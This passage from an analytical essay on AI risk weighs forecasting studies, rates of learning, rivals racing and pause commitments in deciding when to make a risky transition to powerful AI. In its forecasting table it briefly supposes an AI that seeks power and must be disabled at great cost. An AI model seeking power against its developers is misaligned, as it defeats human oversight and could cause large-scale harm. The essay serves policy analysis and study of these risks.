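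The answer to a single question could change one person's estimate of the risk more than it narrows the gap between two people's estimates. As an example of a strong question, Rosenberg and colleagues describe a forecaster who puts the risk at 25% and gives a certain event a 20% chance. If the event happens, the estimate drops to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, the estimate rises to 29.7%. Weighted by their probabilities, the two results average 25%, and the question resolves 4.7% of the uncertainty, or 0.7% a year over the seven years to 2030. Five such questions with unrelated answers would bring the rate to about 3% a year, but nobody asked the participants how they would react to several answers together.

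### Which evidence would move people most

For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 24 people, mostly AI experts, about what would change their minds, and turned the responses into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how far the answer to each question would shift their forecast of extinction from AI by 2100. The scores below compare that shift with the effect of learning for certain whether AI would cause extinction.

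| Question | Score |
|---|---|
| Does AI cause deaths on a large scale, with an ineffectual response, by 2050? | 6.3% |
| Do AI systems shut many people out of voting, housing or their own money by 2030? | 3.6% |
| How much revenue does deep learning earn by 2030? | 1.7% |
| Do developers have to disable an AI that seeks power, at great expense, by 2050? | 1.6% |
| Best-scoring of ten popular questions from forecasting websites | 0.3% |

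Among questions due for an answer by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. Eight people's quick guesses about very small probabilities can't establish the exact scores, but the ranking is still useful. A disaster would change these forecasters' estimates the most, and it might take until 2050 to find out whether it happens.

Smaller accidents may come sooner. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. Experts gave even odds that such an event, if it happens, will happen by 2035. Together, these figures imply roughly a 30% chance of such an event by then.

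### When AI arrives and how dangerous it is

A forecast of catastrophe by 2100 combines the chance that very powerful AI arrives by then with the danger if it does. Only that danger bears on the transition risk. Hadshar reports that in a survey after the 2022 tournament, superforecasters raised their estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 from 0.225% to 1% on the assumption that AI able to replace human labour arrives by 2070. Experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%.

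Evidence about arrival comes quickly. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that experts and superforecasters both underestimated how well language models would soon do on three standard tests. Experts had given the actual results chances of 21% to 44%, and superforecasters 7% to 20%. In spring 2026, the institute asked its newer panel how long a software task, measured by the time it takes a person, AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of that year. The median expert said 3.4 hours, and METR published a result of 3.1 hours before the survey had closed.

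These surprises have done little to settle the argument about danger. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, so their record gives no reason to trust either group more about extinction.

Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that 264 members of the newer panel rated AI's likely effect on society by 2040 in mid-2025 and again nine months later, on a scale where electricity is an 8 and farming a 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, though 74% of the members stayed within one point of their first answer. A technology can matter as much as electricity without being dangerous, so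 the rise could reflect greater hopes as easily as greater fears.

On danger itself, the panel has given only one set of answers. The 2022 tournament also asked for the chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years, which allows a loose comparison:

| Median forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
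| Experts, 2026, if AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, 2026, if AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The experts of 2026 were different people, so the table can't show that anyone changed their mind. The wording of a question can also change the estimates. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, a reader points to a survey of the public in which estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when people answered in odds instead of percentages.

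The last two rows also show how news about when powerful AI will arrive can be mistaken for news about how dangerous it is. Someone who accepts these rows and gives rapid progress a 20% chance should put the risk by 2100 at 3.6%. If they later raise that chance to 60%, their estimate of the risk should rise to 6.8%, even though they have learned nothing about how dangerous powerful AI is once it exists.

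### Forty years of climate sensitivity

Climate science has a much longer record. *Climate sensitivity* is the eventual warming from doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. In 1979 a panel led by the meteorologist Jule Charney put it between 1.5 and 4.5 degrees Celsius. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gave a likely range of 2.5 to 4 degrees.

The width of the range had halved in 42 years, which cut the squared uncertainty by three quarters, or about 3.3% a year. The comparison is rough because Charney's panel did not say how probable its range was, whereas the IPCC's "likely" means a chance of at least two in three.

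Progress was uneven. The IPCC raised the bottom of the range to 2 degrees in 2007 and returned it to 1.5 in 2013. The range was then as wide as it had been 34 years earlier, which would have suggested that research had taught us nothing, but its width halved over the next eight years. The best estimate stayed close to 3 degrees, so a survey of best estimates alone would not have shown the improvement. A few years of stable forecasts about AI are therefore weak evidence that nobody is learning anything. However, some of the climate evidence came from watching the planet warm, and nobody can watch a crossing happen gradually.

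### When new findings mislead

Research can also move beliefs away from the truth. Michael Oppenheimer, Brian O'Neill and Mort Webster called this *negative learning* in a 2008 paper of that name. In one of their cases, better chemical models cut the predicted loss of ozone from more than 15% to less than 5% between 1979 and 1984. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The models had left out reactions on the surfaces of cloud particles.

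Estimates can move away from the truth even when today's estimate equals the average of tomorrow's possible estimates. Good evidence raises the probability of the true answer on average, but it sometimes points the wrong way, as when a dangerous system passes a safety test. More evidence usually corrects such errors, but it does not correct a model that leaves something out, because each new result is interpreted with the same faulty model. In 1984, a few more years of similar modelling might only have made people surer that the ozone layer was safe.

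Underestimating the risk is especially dangerous for someone waiting to make an irreversible transition, because they may go ahead and be unable to turn back when the error is found. If they overestimate the risk, they keep waiting and can still discover the mistake. A fall in the estimated risk therefore needs more checking than a rise, preferably by people using a different method.

### Stubborn people or scarce evidence?

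Karger and colleagues take seriously the possibility that opinions about AI hardly move because people are stubborn. They say the lack of movement would be puzzling if people weighed evidence impartially, but less puzzling if people look for support for what they already think and nobody will soon prove them wrong. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and they overestimated how worried others were.

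The tournament's format may have made this worse. One participant doubted that written comment threads were a good place to change anyone's mind, and another wondered whether strong team identities had made people stubborn. The 2023 study dealt with part of this problem by having opponents talk face to face. Afterwards each side could summarise the other's arguments well, but they still disagreed.

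The two studies show little about how people would respond to new evidence, because participants mostly exchanged arguments about facts that were already available. Participants' forecasts of their own reactions are more useful here, since a person can be unmoved by arguments and still name an experiment that would change their mind. The sceptics said that theoretical arguments did not persuade them but that real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would. Most of the questions in the 2023 study will have answers by 2030, and researchers can then check whether people change their views as much as they predicted.

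Disagreement between experts matters even if everybody is open-minded. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in its panel's forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and half from differences between experts. A decision-maker who doesn't know whom to believe faces both kinds of uncertainty, and evidence that each camp interprets differently will do little to reduce the second.

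### How long a useful wait would be

The records suggest three possible rates for resolving uncertainty. One strong question about AI resolves 0.7% a year, and climate science resolved 3.3% a year. The worried group's estimate fell from 25% to 20% in two months, which resolved 1.3%, or about 8% a year if that pace had continued. The last rate is probably too high for learning about safety, because news came unusually fast that spring and much of it was political.

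In the crossing example, suppose that the evidence arrives in a steady trickle and that the decision-maker can cross or take the fallback at any time. From even odds, waiting is then worthwhile if the share of uncertainty resolved each year is more than about 3.3 times the background hazard. (For the conclusive warnings in the stopping rule, the figure is about 2.9.) If no background catastrophe intervenes, the best policy leads to these average waits:

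| Evidence arrives as fast as | Uncertainty resolved a year | Wait at a hazard of 0.1% | Wait at a hazard of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One strong question about AI | 0.7% | about 60 years | none |
| Climate sensitivity, 1979–2021 | 3.3% | about 45 years | none |
| The worried group in spring 2023 | 8% | about 25 years | about 6 years |

The 60-year wait is hardly worthwhile, because it raises the decision's value only from 57.5 to 58.7. Even a mild preference for getting a good outcome sooner would cancel that gain. At the climate rate, the 45-year wait raises the value to about 63.6.

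Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2026 estimated that, if AI progress is rapid, the chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 is 15% from any cause and 10% from AI. That leaves about 5% for all other causes, so a realistic hazard is about 0.07% a year, and most such catastrophes would leave survivors. On these figures, waiting for evidence can be worthwhile, but it takes decades.

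A short pause would rarely bring enough evidence by itself to change the decision. In the crossing example, the probability that safety is hard has to rise 23 points, from 50% to 73%, before the decision-maker takes the fallback. In two years it would typically move 6 points at the slowest of the three rates, 13 at the climate rate and 20 at the fastest. Anyone who proposes a two-year pause should therefore either expect safety progress during it or be able to name a particular test that will produce results in time and could move the estimate much further than research in general has.

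## Rivals, and decision-makers who do not act on the evidence

The calculations so far, which give waits of a few months to sixty years, assume that nobody else can make the transition in the meantime and that the decision-maker will stop if the evidence is bad. The option to wait is worth much less if a rival may make the transition first, and evidence adds nothing to its value if the decision-maker would go ahead whatever they learned.

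### How a rival destroys the value of waiting

In Pindyck's standard case, a firm should wait until a project is worth twice what it costs. Suppose a second firm can make the same investment, and whichever invests first gets everything. If one firm plans to wait until the project is worth 2 times its cost, the other can invest at 1.99 times. The first firm would then do better to invest at 1.98, and so on down to the point where the project is barely worth its cost. This fear of being beaten to an investment brings back the ordinary net present value rule, and Weeds (2002) starts from it in *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition*.

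Weeds then studies a less extreme race for a patent. Investing only starts a research project, which may succeed at any time, so a firm that starts second can still win. Suppose the patent's value has a volatility of 60% and no expected growth, the interest rate is 4%, and each active firm has a 4% chance a year of making the discovery. The formulas in Weeds's working-paper version then give these starting points:

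| Situation | Patent value at which research starts, as a multiple of its cost |
|---|---|
| One firm with no rival | 12.7 |
| Two firms that race | 5.7 for the first, 12 for the second |
| Two firms that both hold back | 19 |

The last two rows both show equilibria, in which neither firm could gain by changing its plan alone. Both firms may hold back longer than a firm with no rival, because the first to start would provoke the other into starting too. Weeds compares them to long-distance runners who stay in a pack until somebody sprints. At a volatility of 20%, holding back is no longer an equilibrium and the firms race.

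Holding back works only if the rival has time to respond to the first move. A rival may have that time while laboratories are building their capabilities, but could have none after a successful crossing. *Strategic Irreversible Investment* (2024) finds that if firms can pre-empt each other, simple rules for when to invest leave no option value, even when firms invest repeatedly.

### When both rivals would suffer the same catastrophe

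*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* considers two countries close to deploying human-level AI. The first to deploy takes the whole prize, but if its system is unsafe, both countries suffer the same loss.

Suppose deployment costs 10, the prize is worth 100, the system has a 60% chance of being safe, and each country would lose 200 in a catastrophe. Leading is then worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200 − 10 = −30. Following is worth −0.4 × 200 = −80, because the follower faces the same risk of catastrophe and has no chance of the prize.

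| Cost of catastrophe to each country | Lead | Follow | Advantage of leading | Prize at which leading breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 17 |
| 200 | −30 | −80 | 50 | 150 |
| 400 | −110 | −160 | 50 | 283 |

The catastrophe lowers both payoffs equally, so it does not affect the choice between leading and following. Each country prefers to lead whenever the prize is worth more than about 17, even though leading brings a net loss until the prize reaches 150. The paper calls the range between these two values the *suicide region*. A worse catastrophe widens this region but does not make either country more careful.

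The paper therefore predicts that a small disaster would not slow the race. If the disaster convinced both countries that the loss from a catastrophe would be 400 instead of 200, leading would still be better by 50. A disaster could even speed up the race. A country that thinks its own system is 60% likely to be safe, and its rival's only 50%, has an extra reason to lead, worth 20 if the loss from a catastrophe is 200 and 40 if it is 400.

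That prediction is too strong, because a disaster can also change the estimated chance that a system is safe, and this chance does not cancel. If the estimate fell from 60% to 5%, the leader would be giving up 10 for an expected prize of 5, and neither country would want to lead. But they would keep racing at any chance above 10%, so only very bad evidence would stop them.

To restore the value of waiting, the paper proposes a penalty that only the leader pays. Because nobody could collect a fine after extinction, the leader would deposit the money in advance and lose it for deploying without an independent safety certificate. In the paper's formula, the leader would be as careful as a planner who counted both countries' losses if the penalty for an unsafe system were twice the loss to each country, or 400 here. The countries would then race only for a prize above 283. Guaranteeing the follower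 47% of the prize would have the same effect.

The paper acknowledges that nobody could deposit twice the cost of a global catastrophe, but a smaller penalty would still help. With a prize of 100, any penalty above 125 would make following better than leading.

The result depends on a failure harming both countries equally, which is a reasonable assumption about extinction but not about a disaster that mainly hits the country responsible. If the harm from a failure were 200 for the leader and less than 75 for the follower, each country would rather follow. Neither would have a reason to race, either, if the follower could expect at least 42% of the prize without a treaty. So far, no AI company has won the whole market by being first. Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, notes that four companies released frontier models within days of each other in November 2025. Being first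 might win the whole prize if the system could overpower its maker's rivals, and countries may race because they believe it would.

The paper also leaves out an important alternative, which is that both countries wait. It compares only leading with following, as if one country were certain to deploy. If both waited, each would get 0, which is better than −30, and a worse catastrophe would make waiting more attractive. The outcome then depends on whether each country can rely on the other to wait.

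Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, study this problem for two firms that keep advancing a technology until they choose to stop. Every advance might cause a disaster that ends both firms' profits, but a firm that stops keeps earning from what it has already built. Suppose another month of development would permanently raise a firm's profits by 3% if its rival did not advance. Once that month carries more than a 3% chance of disaster, a firm that sees its rival stop will stop too. Each firm then knows that it can end the race by stopping, so if the firms observe each other perfectly, neither goes past this point.

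If each firm would learn too slowly that the other had stopped, both may race until the disaster happens. They certainly will if each is too unsure that the other is rational enough ever to stop. Faster monitoring can make matters worse, because a firm that expects to find out soon whether its rival has stopped may wait for confirmation before stopping itself.

### Why a compulsory delay can backfire

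Qi's own model leads to different policy advice. Two companies are developing AI systems that get better and safer with time, and the first to release gets 70% of the market. If one unit of time in Qi's numerical example is a year, the policies compare as follows:

| Policy | Years until release | Quality at release, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.38 | 32% |
| Compulsory delay of 0.19 years | 0.38 | 17% |
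| Tax equal to the expected harm | 0.78 | 54% |
| Joint commitment that both companies keep | 2.40 | 91% |
| Best minimum quality standard | 2.64 | 93% |

The compulsory delay makes the released systems worse. A company must announce that its system is finished and then leave it unchanged while a regulator reviews it. The companies race to announce first, so they finish development 0.19 years earlier and release on the same date as before. Qi finds that a delay improves quality if companies can keep working on the system during the wait.

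The tax makes companies count the harm they might do, but they still gain by being first, so a penalty is not enough in Qi's model. A minimum standard works better because a company cannot get ahead by releasing a system that does not meet it. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, however, a large enough penalty is sufficient.

Like the launch policy in Bostrom's model, a standard depends on the state of the system instead of the date. Qi assumes that a regulator can measure quality accurately, but a standard for superintelligence would be only as good as its safety tests.

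### An actor that fears its own defeat

Rivals can also make an actor accept a higher transition risk, because under Binder's rule the acceptable risk rises with the background hazard. For humanity, that hazard might be 0.1% a year. A government that fears conquest, or a company that fears bankruptcy, will count its own defeat as a catastrophe too, and might put the hazard at 1% a year.

With safety progress of 10% a year, this raises the accepted risk from about 1% to 9%. If the risk starts at 20%, the government crosses after about 8 years instead of 30. With humanity's own hazard still at 0.1%, its chance of coming through safely falls from 96% to 90%.

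Publishing safety research can bring such an actor's crossing forward. If the transition risk is 12%, the government would wait nearly three years for it to fall to 9%. If a new technique cut the risk to 8%, the government would cross at once. The risk at crossing would be slightly lower, but everyone else would lose nearly three years in which to make crossing safer or persuade the government to wait.

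### A lead over rivals as an expiry date

A developer with a one-year lead has an option to wait that expires in about a year, so evidence that arrives later cannot help it decide whether to cross first.

Evidence that arrives in time may not help either. Suppose that in the crossing example the leader can learn whether safety is hard before its rival catches up, but the rival will cross regardless. After bad news, staying out no longer secures the fallback of 40. If the rival's system is equally dangerous and both would share the benefits of success, staying out is worth 20, the same as crossing. Waiting to learn is then worth 55.2, crossing now is worth 57.5, and the quasi-option value is zero.

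Now let *c* be the chance that the rival would also stop after bad news. Waiting is worth 55.2 + 9.6*c*, so it is better than crossing now if *c* is above 24%. If the leader would get nothing from a rival's success, *c* must be above 62%. This gives the leader a reason to share alarming test results, which are far more useful if the rival stops too.

A year is also a short time to learn. At the three rates of learning estimated earlier, the probability that safety is hard would typically move by 4, 9 or 14 points in a year, but it has to rise by 23 points before the decision-maker takes the fallback. Gan asks what a regulator could still achieve in that time. The one-year figure comes from the AI Futures Project, which estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead and that a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped.

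Gan's regulator wants to keep the danger below about 1.6% a month for each of three companies without delaying any stage of development by more than 12 months. Without safety research, the final system would be 57 times too dangerous, so researchers have to halve the danger almost six times. At the productivity Gan assumes, one halving takes about three months if all computing power goes to safety.

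If the regulator can rule out only productivity below 0.69 times the assumed level, Gan's plan needs a full year of safety work before development resumes. If it can rule out anything below the assumed level, 7.5 months are enough. Better evidence saves four and a half months of the lead and reduces the loss to customers. The regulator could instead keep the longer plan to lower the risk. At the assumed productivity, the chance of catastrophe is 8% under the shorter plan and 2% under the longer one. The longer plan also puts more computing power into safety after development resumes.

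A regulator who enforced the monthly limit without this evidence could lose the lead altogether. If research were half as productive as assumed, slowing development to stay within the limit would use up 25 months. Even at the limit, the danger over 30 months would add up to a 77% chance of catastrophe. Gan treats the year as fixed, although a real rival might speed up or slow down in response.

### Whether rivals can hold the option together

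Some leaders of AI companies say they want to wait together. In January 2026, as Fudenberg and Koh recount, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor joined, and answered "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed but thought an enforceable deal would be very hard to reach. In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that slower development could provide an extra year or two for safety research and testing.

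Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably. Karpf objects that Anthropic was winning the race at the time and questions whether the industry should regulate itself. The objection affects the value of waiting because a rival is less likely to stop if it suspects the leader of protecting its position. Cheng (2026) points to other forces still pushing for faster development in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*.

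Antitrust law could also stop companies from agreeing to wait, since it restricts agreements between competitors. Large AI companies have called for an exemption. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call that request a ruse and propose another way to structure talks about safety.

A law could slow every company without requiring them to agree with each other, but it might come too late. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares slow political institutions to Treebeard in *The Lord of the Rings*, who needs a whole day to say hello. An American law also would not bind developers in other countries, so it could preserve the option only while those developers stayed behind or chose to wait too.

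### When bad news would not stop the crossing

Even a decision-maker with no rivals gains nothing from evidence they would ignore. In the crossing example, someone who would ignore the evidence has a quasi-option value of zero and should cross now, because waiting is worth only 55.2 to them.

If the decision-makers have a chance *k* of stopping, waiting is worth 55.2 + 9.6*k*. With a rival who shares the benefits of success, both sides have to stop, so waiting is worth 55.2 + 9.6*kc*, where *c* is the rival's chance of stopping. If each side independently has a 50% chance of stopping, both stop 25% of the time, which is barely enough to justify waiting.

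In the basic example, ignoring bad news would be irrational, because the fallback is worth 40 and crossing is worth only 20. A company's own interests may still favor crossing, because its owners would collect much of the gain from success while other people would bear most of the loss from failure. After years of investment, its managers may also find it easier to decide that the test was flawed than to stop.

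Companies can try to solve this by committing themselves before they see the result. Qi finds that nonbinding promises to delay release have no effect. Promises work only if rivals can observe and punish a breach. They are easier to sustain when being first brings a smaller advantage and when companies care more about future profits.

Anthropic once had a policy to pause development or delay deployment if its safety measures fell behind. Qi recounts that it dropped this commitment in February 2026, and that its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said that stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone" if rivals carried on. In the example, he is right if *c* is zero and both would share the benefits of success. But a promise that a company can rewrite when competition intensifies is a weak commitment. The company could instead promise to stop if its rivals accept the same rule and let inspectors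 check that everyone follows it.

A credible commitment has to specify the test and the result that will stop the crossing, and somebody other than the developer should judge whether the system has passed. That result should also be strong enough evidence to justify stopping. In the crossing example, starting from even odds, a failed test with a likelihood ratio below 2.75 is too weak, and stopping after one would mean giving up a crossing that was still worth making. A regulator may find it easier to keep to a rule that allows for new evidence, as Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limit does, than to a date that later evidence makes look mistaken.

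Breaking the commitment must also cost more than the developer would gain by crossing. If a company expects to gain $30 billion by launching after a failed test, a $10 billion deposit will not stop it. A regulator who cannot demand a larger deposit would need the power to block the launch.
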